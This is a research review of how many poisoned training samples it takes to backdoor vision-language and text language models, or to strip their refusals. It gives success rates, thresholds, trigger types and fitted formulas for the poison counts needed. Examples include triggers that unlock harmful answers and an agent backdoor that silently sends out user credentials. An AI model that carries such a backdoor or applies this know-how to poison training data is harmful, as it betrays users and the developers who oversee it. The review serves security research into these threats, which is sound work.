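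In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), an overlapping group of researchers, tested six triggers on OpenFlamingo at a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 10%. At 0.1%, the overlay trigger succeeded 44.9% of the time and the other five less than 1%. At 10%, all six succeeded at least 76% of the time. The researchers then built a much larger set of about 350,000 captioning instructions and poisoned 0.2%, 0.5% or 1% of it.

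The results of these two experiments fit together much better when compared by the number of poisoned samples than by the fraction. With 0.5% of samples poisoned, the patch succeeded 24.1% of the time in the first experiment and 97.5% in the second. The paper doesn't state the size of the first tuning set, but it was probably a little over 20,000 samples. The researchers mention rewriting 40,000 answers to make two alternative versions of it, and *VL-Trojan* used a captioning set of about 23,200 samples from the same collection. The next table assumes 23,000 samples for this smaller set and gives results on COCO images.

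| Poison count (k) | Fraction (p) | Tuning set | Overlay | Patch | Low-frequency pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 23 | 0.1% | Smaller | 44.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| About 115 | 0.5% | Smaller | 92.1% | 24.1% | 0.8% |
| About 230 | 1% | Smaller | 96.8% | 75.2% | 35.5% |
| About 700 | 0.2% | Larger | 99.5% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| About 1,150 | 5% | Smaller | 99.8% | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| About 1,750 | 0.5% | Larger | 99.9% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
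| About 2,300 | 10% | Smaller | 99.8% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| About 3,500 | 1% | Larger | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

For each trigger, the combined results from both sets rise with the number of poisoned samples, apart from dips of about two points or less near the top. They don't rise consistently with the poisoned fraction. With the low-frequency pattern, for example, poisoning 0.2% of the larger set gave 76.5%, while poisoning 0.5% of the smaller set gave 0.8%.

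The pattern is suggestive but does not come from a controlled test. The larger set combined several sources, including restyled versions of the images and rewritten answers, and this variety may have made the triggers easier to learn. A larger set also means more training steps. The researchers do not report repeated runs, and the size of the smaller set is an estimate. A better experiment would add clean samples of the same kind to a fixed number of poisoned ones.

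*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks* also shows that an otherwise sufficient number of poisoned samples can fail if the poisoned images don't resemble the ones on which the attacker later uses the trigger. At a 5% poisoning rate, the patch worked 99.5% of the time when the training and test images were all ordinary photographs. When the researchers redrew all the training images in an expressionist style, the patch's success on ordinary photographs fell to 7.7%. With a more realistic style, it fell to 14.3%. The overlay stayed above 98% in both cases. Leaving 2% of the training images in their original form raised the patch's success to 87.6% with the expressionist style and 44.5% with the more realistic one. An attacker whose poison joins a large and varied dataset probably gets this benefit automatically.

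### When the captions are true

The attacks described so far all pair an image with a false answer. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) left the captions unchanged and altered only the images. It used an image generator to blend features of a triggered picture into an ordinary one, so that the result still looked natural and matched its caption. The aim was to make the model describe people as dogs whenever the trigger appeared.

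On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this attack succeeded about 60% of the time at 2% poison and nearly 80% at 4%. At the default 5%, it reached 85.8% on image descriptions, compared with 91.8% to 94.9% for four attacks that used false captions. Five older methods that leave captions unchanged, most of them designed for image classifiers, reached 7.4% to 11.5%. Guo and colleagues do not give the size of the training set, so readers cannot convert the poison percentages into numbers of samples.

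The attack probably needs a fairly large share of the data because its captions are true, so the model has to learn the association from subtle features in the images. A false caption would pair the trigger directly with the text the attacker wants. The attacker uses true captions, despite their lower efficiency, to get past checks that compare images with their captions.

### An earlier stage of training

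An attacker can also poison the vision encoder before anyone builds a VLM around it. CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, learned through contrastive training to give matching images and captions similar features and mismatched ones different features. It doesn't write text, so it has no refusals for poisoning to remove. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis fooled a CLIP model by poisoning 0.01% of the image–caption pairs, according to *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks*.

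In a collection of three million pairs, this would be 300 poisoned pairs. The fraction is a tenth of the lowest one tested on OpenFlamingo, but the count is similar to those at which a patch trigger partly worked there. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of training differ and the encoder was being trained in one case and frozen in the other. Still, it shows that a small fraction of a web-scale dataset can contain enough examples to implant a backdoor.

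### Why the doses differ

The table below lists the main results, with the one-image result from *ImgTrojan* for comparison. The studies measured success differently. *ImgTrojan* used a judge model to assess harmful answers, *BackdoorVLM* checked the opening words, and the other studies looked for a particular object in the text.

| Study and trigger | k | n | p | Target | Model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
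| *ImgTrojan*, memorised image | 1 | 9,198 | 0.011% | Harmful answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.0% |
| *VL-Trojan*, computed patch and text | 23 | About 23,200 | 0.1% | Wrong object | OpenFlamingo | Over 80% |
| *VL-Trojan*, computed patch and text | 116 | About 72,500 | 0.16% | Wrong object | OpenFlamingo | 99.98% |
| *VL-Trojan*, ordinary patch | 116 | About 23,200 | 0.5% | Wrong object | OpenFlamingo | 37.3% |
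| *BackdoorVLM*, text | 200 | About 20,200 | 1% | Harmful answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.7–99.9% |
| *BackdoorVLM*, overlay | 200 | About 20,200 | 1% | Harmful answers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.0% |
| *BackdoorVLM*, patch | 200 | About 20,200 | 1% | Harmful answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.3% |
| *BackdoorVLM*, patch | 1,000 | About 21,000 | 5% | Harmful answers | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 99.7% |
| *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks*, overlay | About 700 | About 350,000 | 0.2% | Wrong object | OpenFlamingo | 99.5% |
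| *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks*, patch | About 700 | About 350,000 | 0.2% | Wrong object | OpenFlamingo | 80.0% |
| *CBV*, altered image with true caption | Not given | Not given | 2% | Wrong object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | About 60% |

Even triggers with the same name are not always comparable. With 0.5% of samples poisoned on OpenFlamingo, the overlay trigger succeeded 30.7% of the time in *VL-Trojan* and 92.1% in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks*, although the models and training settings were very similar. The overlays may have differed in content or strength. The number of poisoned samples needed for one patch or overlay is therefore a poor guide to the number needed for another.

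Memorising a single item is the easiest task in the table, because the model can rely on any feature of the image. With a general trigger, only one feature is consistent across images, and the model has to learn from the training examples to ignore the rest.

The number of poisoned samples needed depends on whether the trigger stands out to the model. The clearest evidence comes from *VL-Trojan*, which compared two patches on the same model at 58 poisoned samples. The computed patch, which the encoder gave distinctive features, succeeded 96.7% of the time, while the ordinary one succeeded 0.7% of the time. Being easy for a person to see doesn't necessarily make a trigger easier for the model to learn. In *BackdoorVLM*, a wave pattern covering the whole image was harder for LLaVA to learn than a small patch once the dose reached 1,000 samples.

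Another experiment in *BackdoorVLM* supports this explanation. It trained LLaVA on 200 samples that contained both a trigger word and an ordinary patch. The model learned the word and ignored the patch, complying 99.9% of the time when only the word was present and never when only the patch was. *BackdoorVLM* then added training examples with only one trigger, to teach the model to react only when both were present. Success fell to 24.0% with the ordinary patch, but was 99.3% with a patch computed in the same way as *VL-Trojan*'s. So 200 samples were enough for LLaVA to learn a rule that required both triggers, as long as it could easily detect them.

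The number of samples needed also depends on the response the attacker wants. In *BackdoorVLM*, a one-word trigger jailbroke LLaVA almost every time at a 1% poisoning rate, but it made the model swap one object for another in only 73.0% of tests. The benchmark requires only a fixed opening to count a jailbreak as successful, while a swap requires the model to change one part of an otherwise accurate answer. *VL-Trojan* found that success with 23 samples tended to fall as the target answer grew from one word to six. The number of samples needed to make a model name the wrong object could therefore overestimate or underestimate the number needed to make it comply with harmful requests.

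The effect of training different parts of the model is less clear. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks*, eight triggers at 5% poison each succeeded less than 4% of the time on LLaVA. The researchers suggest this was because they updated few of its parameters, which fits Tao and colleagues' finding that their attack had little effect when they trained only the projector. But in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks*, doubling the poison to 10% raised the overlay trigger's success rate from 3.2% to 99.3%. In *BackdoorVLM*, the patch produced jailbreaks at least 97.1% of the time at 5% poison, whether the researchers trained only LLaVA's vision encoder, only its language model or the whole model. The attack worked equally well with a lightweight method that updates a small number of added weights, so having few trainable weights is evidently not enough to stop a backdoor.

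Those jailbreak results are too close to 100% to show whether training the vision encoder would reduce the necessary dose. Results on harder targets suggest that it might. When the patch had to make LLaVA describe a completely different picture, the attack at the 5% dose succeeded 59.5% of the time with the encoder frozen and 98.4% with everything trained. Many newer recipes train the encoder, which could learn to recognise a patch that a frozen encoder barely detects. *BackdoorVLM* varied the trained parts only at the 5% dose, so the smallest dose for a patch under these newer recipes is unknown and could be well below the 200 to 1,000 samples needed for LLaVA.

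## Can a few harmful samples weaken refusals without a trigger?

An attacker who doesn't mind the model misbehaving for everyone can leave out the trigger and add examples of harmful requests getting helpful answers. Ten such examples can be enough to make a text-only language model answer most harmful requests. VLMs also refuse less often after tuning on data that contains harmful samples, but they can stop refusing many harmful requests even when the data contains none. Nobody seems to have measured how many harmful samples it takes to weaken refusals further.

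### What the model learns

Without a trigger, the poisoned requests look like any other harmful requests. The model may memorise those examples, but it may also become more willing to answer harmful requests in general.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, once without a trigger and once with one. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers with the worst score, rose from 1.8% before tuning to 91.8% after tuning without a trigger. For the backdoor, they added a trigger phrase to the harmful requests and mixed in 100 examples of the model refusing such requests without the phrase. That model's harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the trigger and 4.2% without it.

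The 330 requests would expose the first model but probably not the second. A safety test that leaves out images can also miss refusals weakened without a trigger. When Gulati and Raval trained the smallest number of weights they tried, Gemma3-4B's average misconduct score was 39.12 on questions about images but 1.19 on text-only questions, close to the original model's score.

### Ten to a hundred examples in text-only models

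The 100-example result comes from an experiment in which Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for five passes over 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. None of these examples appeared in the test.

| Harmful examples | Harmfulness rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before tuning) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
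| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training Llama-2 on ten examples took five weight updates. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost nearly all its refusals after training on ten examples, the smallest number tested, so fewer may be enough for that model.

These sets contained no clean data, so the poison fraction was 100% at every dose. Poisoning someone else's dataset with ten hidden examples is harder, but this series doesn't measure how much harder. The content of the other data also matters. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the 100 harmful ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 safe examples, 26.4% with 50, and 23.0% with 100, when half the training set was still harmful.

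Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, mixed harmful examples into ordinary text. Each training set for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had 5,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50 or 100 were harmful (0.2% to 2%). They tried five learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, and tested the models after each of five passes through the data. The score, from 0 to 1, combined how willing the models were to answer 60 harmful requests with how specific and convincing their answers were.

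Harmfulness tended to rise with the dose, the learning rate and the number of passes. Models tuned only on the benign text showed limited harm that varied little between settings. There is therefore no single threshold, because the same ten examples can have very little or a great deal of effect depending on how aggressive the training is. Murphy and colleagues conclude that as few as ten can remove refusals almost entirely. However, the most effective examples at low doses had a jailbreak text in the request, and the test requests contained the same text, so it works much like a trigger.

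Plain harmful examples did much less to GPT-4. With 0.5% of the data harmful, it refused 88% to 95% of plain requests after three to five training passes, and its harmfulness score was at most 0.06. If the training set again held 5,000 examples, 25 of them were harmful. Including one of the jailbreak texts in both training and testing cut refusals to 41% to 52%. GPT-4o's harmfulness score was about 0.35 after tuning on data with 2% plain harmful examples, and at least 0.7 when the training and test requests also shared an instruction about writing style.

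The GPT-4 and GPT-4o results suggest that an untriggered attack needs more samples than a triggered one, even though the model has no trigger to learn. A trigger may help because the model can change its behaviour on a narrow set of inputs without losing the rest of its safety training. The same comparison gave inconsistent results on Llama and Qwen, and Murphy and colleagues have no firm explanation.

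### Refusals lost to harmless data

Tuning can also weaken refusals when nobody has poisoned the data. Qi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on each of two popular text instruction sets, and its harmfulness rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% with one set and 12.1% with the other. When they connected the model to a CLIP vision encoder and tuned it on LLaVA's original instruction data, as a developer would to build a VLM, the rate rose from zero to 18.8%.

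The loss of refusals can be much larger in a model that is already a VLM. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) tested Qwen2-VL-7B before and after tuning only its language model on OmniAlign-V, a general-purpose image instruction set. Without any adversarial input, the original model failed to refuse 0.38% of harmful requests, and the tuned one failed to refuse 45.38%. If someone had slipped ten harmful samples into that dataset and compared the tuned model with the original, they would have found a rise of about 45 points even if the ten samples had done nothing.

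New training may weaken refusals through forgetting, by overwriting what the model learned in safety training. It could also weaken them because instruction data rewards the model for answering every request. Some evidence favours the second explanation. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) found that LLaVA models became safer when some harmless prompts in their tuning data had refusals as answers. Those examples contained no harmful requests, so the refusals themselves seem to matter.

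The poison-free comparison therefore has to use the same clean data and settings as the poisoned run, because the choice of harmless data can itself change how often a model complies. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) showed this in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, using models that take speech as input. Before tuning, Kimi-Audio answered 4.62% of harmful spoken requests. After tuning on a random quarter, half or three-quarters of one harmless dataset, it answered 5.38%, 2.88% and 32.69%, respectively. After tuning on the quarter whose wording was closest in meaning to harmful requests, it answered 87.12%. If the control model is tuned on the wrong part of the same dataset, its compliance rate could be off by tens of percentage points.

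The layout of the answers may also affect refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened refusals the most.

The clean control also needs the same search over training settings as the poisoned model. If researchers try many learning rates to find the most harmful poisoned model but train the clean one only once, some of the difference will come from the search. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for text-only models, avoids this by running the same search for harmless and harmful tuning. Harmful samples can still raise the attack success rate (ASR) beyond the effect of clean data. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), tuning Llama-2 and Mistral on harmless mathematics, sentiment and code data raised the ASR, and adding harmful samples raised it further.

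### How much of the loss comes from harmful samples?

Let A₀ be the ASR before tuning, A_c the ASR after tuning on clean data, and A_p the ASR after tuning on the same data with poison. The share of the rise due to the poison is then

share = (A_p − A_c) / (A_p − A₀)

This formula works only when clean tuning raises the ASR. In the one-image experiment, clean tuning lowered the ASR, so the formula would attribute 133% of the rise to the poison. The difference A_p − A_c is safer to report, but the share is useful for VLMs that refuse less often after ordinary tuning.

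In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), Zong, Bohdal and colleagues ran Llama Guard over LLaVA-1.5's public tuning data. It classified 247 of the 665,298 samples as unsafe, or about 0.037%. These samples included sexual material, insults aimed at religions, references to drug abuse and jailbreak prompts, and nobody is known to have planted them. The jailbreak prompts suggest that at least some of the unsafe samples came from the set's roughly 40,000 text-only conversations, not from its images.

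The researchers then retrained LLaVA-1.5 without the flagged samples and compared it with the version trained on all the data and with Vicuna, the language model LLaVA-1.5 was built from. All the test requests were text only. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. One test used 500 harmful requests, another added an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase, and a third used 200 unsafe questions from XSTest, a set that also checks for needless refusals. The researchers repeated the training with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole language model.

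The last column below applies the formula to the 7-billion-parameter results.

| Test and training method | Vicuna (A₀) | Without flagged samples (A_c) | All data (A_p) | Share due to flagged samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, full tuning | 3.28% | 5.77% | 6.45% | 21% |
| Agreeable opening, full tuning | 69.42% | 73.27% | 78.27% | 56% |
| XSTest unsafe, full tuning | 9.50% | 22.50% | 26.50% | 24% |
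| Plain requests, LoRA | 3.28% | 5.96% | 10.62% | 63% |
| Agreeable opening, LoRA | 69.42% | 75.96% | 82.31% | 49% |
| XSTest unsafe, LoRA | 9.50% | 21.50% | 31.00% | 44% |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the share ranges from 22% to 86%. The range is wide partly because the differences are small. With full tuning, removing the flagged samples changed the 7-billion-parameter model's answers to only three or four of the 500 plain requests and eight of the 200 XSTest questions. A second training run might have changed as many by chance. Still, the ASR fell in all twelve comparisons across the two model sizes, which makes it fairly likely that the flagged samples did some harm. The calculation may also understate their share, because Llama Guard probably missed some harmful samples, which stayed in the "clean" set.

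Tests with images give less reason to blame the flagged samples. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with unsafe samples filtered out. Its ASR was 50.60% on one set of harmful image requests, against 48.81% for the ordinary model, and both scored 62% on a second set. Filtering may have had no effect because the ordinary model was already so willing to answer harmful requests about images. If the model fails to refuse mostly because it lacks image-based safety training, a few hundred harmful samples can't raise the ASR much further.

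Zong and colleagues also found that the original data did more damage with LoRA than with full tuning, although LoRA trains fewer weights. When they removed the flagged samples, the two methods gave similar results, so those samples probably caused the extra damage. They suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from other work, that tuning more of the model harms safety more. Gulati and Raval's scores also rose as they trained more weights, from 39.12 at the smallest LoRA size to 71.38 at the largest. These results can all be true because the damage depends on the learning rate and the data as well as the number of weights trained.

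### The missing dose-response curve for VLMs

The comparison of LLaVA-1.5 with and without its flagged samples covers only two doses, zero and 247. Gulati and Raval come closer to a dose-response curve because they also made 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their 1,500 samples harmful. The misconduct score was 39.12 at 10% and 70.71 at 100%, which suggests that the first 10% causes more than half the damage.

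That reading depends on the 39.12, which may be a mistake. The main comparison is also with the untuned model rather than one tuned only on the harmless samples, so some of the first jump could come from tuning itself, although harmless data seems less likely to teach a model racial stereotypes than to weaken its refusals. The lowest dose is fifteen times the ten examples Qi and colleagues used, and the misconduct score does not measure refusals.

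There appears to be no published dose-response curve showing how a VLM's refusal rate changes with the number of untriggered harmful samples in its training data. Producing one would require adding different numbers of these samples, from zero to a few hundred, to the same clean data, training several times at each dose, and testing with harmful requests both with and without images.

The attacker in the existing experiments also had more control than someone who can supply only captions, because the poisoned samples in the dose series paired a loaded question with a harmful answer. A false caption can teach the model to write harmful text about a picture without showing it a harmful request. It is unknown whether that would weaken refusals in general. The text-only experiments do not settle this, because their harmful examples included both the request and the answer.

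## Does the count or the fraction decide success in language models?

Researchers have tested text-only language models by keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed and changing the amount of clean data, which hardly anyone has tried with VLMs. In most of these experiments, the count decided whether the attack worked, and the fraction had little influence. The count needed ranges from about twenty to about a thousand, depending on what the model has to learn and how the developer trains it. Some results from 2026 also suggest that the kind of clean data can matter more than the amount.

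### From a percentage to a number

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues set this at 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Developers train larger models on more text, often about 20 tokens for each parameter, so a fixed percentage means more poisoned text as models grow. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the average length used in that paper.

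Souly and colleagues reviewed papers on fine-tuning attacks and found that none had measured how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Many reported the amount of poisoned data only as a percentage.

### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, each pairing a trigger with gibberish. To separate the effect of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with all three numbers of poisoned documents and three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

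They then had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is very high for gibberish. A rise of 50 made the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack still worked when the fraction fell more than twentyfold, but it failed with 100 documents instead of 250. Souly and colleagues tested no counts in between, so the minimum may be lower than 250.

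Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training. At a given point, they had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text, yet their perplexity had risen by similar amounts. The increases were most similar in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

The larger models also had more data, so two effects could be cancelling out. More clean text could weaken the poison, while a bigger model could learn it more easily, since larger models tend to learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may contribute. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, provide evidence that it does. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents that issue computer commands. With the more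 effective of their two triggers, the backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command on 13.1% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion.

The extra runs on half and double the data are a cleaner test because they vary the amount of text fourfold but keep the model the same. They show little sign that more text dilutes the poison, but fourfold is a narrow range.

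### Why the models learned to write gibberish

An attacker would rather have a model that answers harmful requests than one that outputs gibberish, but Souly and colleagues could not measure that during pretraining. At this stage a model has not learned to refuse, so it continues harmful text as readily as any other text, with or without a trigger. To test a jailbreak backdoor, they would have had to put every model through instruction and safety training first, and they could not have followed the backdoor as it developed. Gibberish, however, is easy to detect at any point in training.

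It is also easy to learn, since the model doesn't have to understand the request or produce anything coherent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore argues that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as a policy for stealing data. The largest model tested was also far smaller than frontier models. The objection is fair, and Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviours need more samples.

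They did try a more demanding behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with publicly released intermediate checkpoints, on data in which the share of poisoned samples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Runs trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates, even though those with the lowest share had trained on about fifty times as much other data.

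### Fine-tuning a model to comply when triggered

The fine-tuning experiments come closer to the question about VLMs, because the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. The sets contained three kinds of example:

- harmless instructions with ordinary answers
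- harmful requests with the trigger, followed by harmful answers (the poison)
- harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals

Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the tuned models complied with new harmful requests. They trained five models for each setting and reported the median. The success rate rose similarly with the number of poisoned samples at all three sizes. Without the trigger, the models still refused.

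When the experiment was repeated with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the amount of clean data again made little difference, although this model needed more poisoned samples than Llama. OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the higher number comes from the model or from the training settings.

The refusals, the third kind of example, limit what these results prove. Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many refusals as poisoned samples, so a set with 20 poisoned samples had 20 refusals whether it contained 1,000 samples or 100,000. Nearly all of the added clean data was harmless instructions, and half of the harmful requests always came with the trigger and a harmful answer. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data hardly dilutes a backdoor, but not what would happen if the refusals grew with the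 dataset, as they might when a developer expands every part of a training set together.

In the experiments by Qi and colleagues without a trigger, adding safe examples greatly reduced the damage from harmful ones. It isn't obvious that this would also happen with a trigger, because the model can fit both kinds of example by refusing when the trigger is absent and complying when it is present. Extra refusals might make the model more reluctant in general, or they might only teach it to rely more heavily on the trigger.

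The tuning was also rougher than a careful developer's would be. On 100 questions from a science test, a model's score fell from 84% to 41% after Souly and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 samples without any poison. A model whose tuning set included 100 poisoned samples scored 54%. They attribute part of the drop to the models' trouble answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

### How little the size of the dataset matters

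To describe the Llama results, Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple formulas to fit the data. It found

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the training set and k the poison count, as before. Each added poisoned sample shrinks the exponent on n by 14%, so the size of the dataset matters less and less. With 20 poisoned samples, the exponent is already down to about −0.05.

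The table shows the success rates that the formula gives.

| Poison | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 samples | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 samples | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 samples | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| 0.1% of the data (1, 10 or 100 samples) | 0.2% | 11% | 86% |

Success depends mostly on the count. The first four rows each hold the count fixed, and their success rates are nearly constant across dataset sizes. Dataset size has a visible effect only at low counts, where the attack is unreliable anyway. The last row holds the fraction fixed, and its success rate rises from almost nothing to the highest rate the formula allows.

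Solving the formula for k gives the count needed for a chosen success rate:

k = [ln ln n − ln ln(0.86/ASR)] / 0.151

For a rate of 50%, this comes to 17 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Squaring the dataset size, for example from a thousand samples to a million, raises the number of poisoned samples by only ln 2 / 0.151, or about 4.6.

That last calculation goes beyond the data, and Souly and colleagues warn against relying on any single equation. Many formulas give similar results within the range they tested, and the program can produce a different formula if it is given different data points or allowed different mathematical operations. They also had the program pick the simplest formula that included both k and n, so the presence of n is not in itself evidence that dataset size matters.

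Their formula for the language-switching test on GPT-3.5, ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^k), is another reason for caution, because it describes the shape of the curve better than the position of the threshold. It predicts 80% success at about 32 samples for n = 1,000 and 37 for n = 100,000, but in the experiments the models needed between 50 and 90. Rounding may explain the difference, since any constant between 0.85 and 0.95 rounds to 0.9, and for n = 1,000 those values give anything from about 20 to 65 samples.

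The fit for Pythia does not include n: ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^k). Here k probably counts batches (a batch is the group of samples behind a single weight update). If it counted samples, about three poisoned samples would be enough for 80% success. In one of the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues used batches of 1,024 samples, all poisoned, and four batches were enough for a high success rate, consistent with the 90% that the formula gives for k = 4.

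### What moves the threshold

Training settings, most clearly the learning rate, changed the number of poisoned samples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In the language-switching test on GPT-3.5, with 1,000 samples in total, reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned samples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as large. Llama also needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates.

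The number of poisoned samples a model needs also depends on how they are spread across batches. In the Pythia experiments, 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in a poisoned batch were poisoned, and the model needed more poisoned samples in total when that share was higher. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that several poisoned samples in one batch contribute to only one update. The four fully poisoned batches are consistent with this, since they contained about 4,100 poisoned samples but produced only four updates. In a large dataset, a real attacker's samples would rarely share a batch, so the number of poisoned samples and the number of poisoned updates would be almost equal.

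The third factor is when the poisoned samples appear in training. Scattering them at random worked best. When they all came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean data that followed mostly erased the backdoor. When they all came at the end, 100 samples were very effective but 20 were not, even though 20 at the start could teach the model the backdoor. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that tuning on harmless data first makes the backdoor harder to learn.

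The end-of-training results are an exception to the general rule because the amount of clean data did matter. The attacker needed fewer poisoned samples after about 1,000 harmless ones than after about 10,000. The effect also depended on the learning rate. Many developers lower it gradually during training, and when it was lowered this way, poison at the end had little effect because the last updates were so small.

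### A backdoor that teaches only agreement

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold with poisoned samples that contain no harmful answers. Each sample was a harmful request with a one-word trigger, answered only with "Sure". They mixed 5 to 250 of these into tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and trained two Llama models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) for one pass over the data. Like Souly and colleagues, they added one refusal for every poisoned sample. They tested each model on 100 new harmful requests that it had refused before tuning, used GPT-4o to judge the responses, and took the median of three runs.

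The rate at which the models answered "Sure" to triggered requests rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned samples. This threshold was about the same for every dataset size and for both models. Above it, 60–80% of the answers went on to give harmful content that was absent from the tuning data. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, almost always answered "Sure" and then stopped when there were more than about 50 poisoned samples. Its agreement rate was close to 100%, but its attack success rate was close to zero. Under the scoring rule in *BackdoorVLM*, which checks only how an answer opens, these empty replies would have counted as a nearly perfect attack. The number of poisoned samples needed to make a model agree therefore shouldn't be taken as the number needed to make it give harmful help, even when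 both are measured in the same experiment.

Tan and colleagues also removed every harmful request from the tuning data, leaving only harmless questions with the trigger and the one-word answer. The models then needed about 150 samples to agree reliably. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered requests, compared with 5% without the trigger. So the attack needs more samples and is much weaker when the poison doesn't resemble the requests the attacker cares about.

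These results agree with the fixed-count rule, but over a narrower range than before, since the dataset grew only tenfold. The design also has the same weakness, because the number of refusals increases with the amount of poison, not with the size of the dataset.

### Harder behaviours need more samples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt in 2026 to vary both the count and the fraction. They tuned Qwen3-4B as an agent that issues commands to other software. When the trigger was present, the agent was supposed to carry out the user's task and add a command that sent out the user's credentials, without mentioning it. They trained 161 models, each on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

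No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Most models trained on about 1,000 or more did. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the models by the fraction of poison instead, they found no steady trend. Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. Four models trained on the same mixture with different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

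The experiment confirms that a high fraction can't make up for a low count, but it provides little evidence about very low fractions, because 750 poisoned examples always made up at least about 19% of the data. These runs therefore can't show whether 1,000 examples would still be enough among a million.

The threshold is also far above the 20 to 50 samples that were enough for a jailbreak. The behaviour was more complicated, because the model had to produce an exact extra command without disturbing the rest of its answer. The trigger was a detail of the date given to the model, which may be harder to notice than an odd word in a request. A 90% success rate is also a strict standard. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it doesn't show which raised the count.

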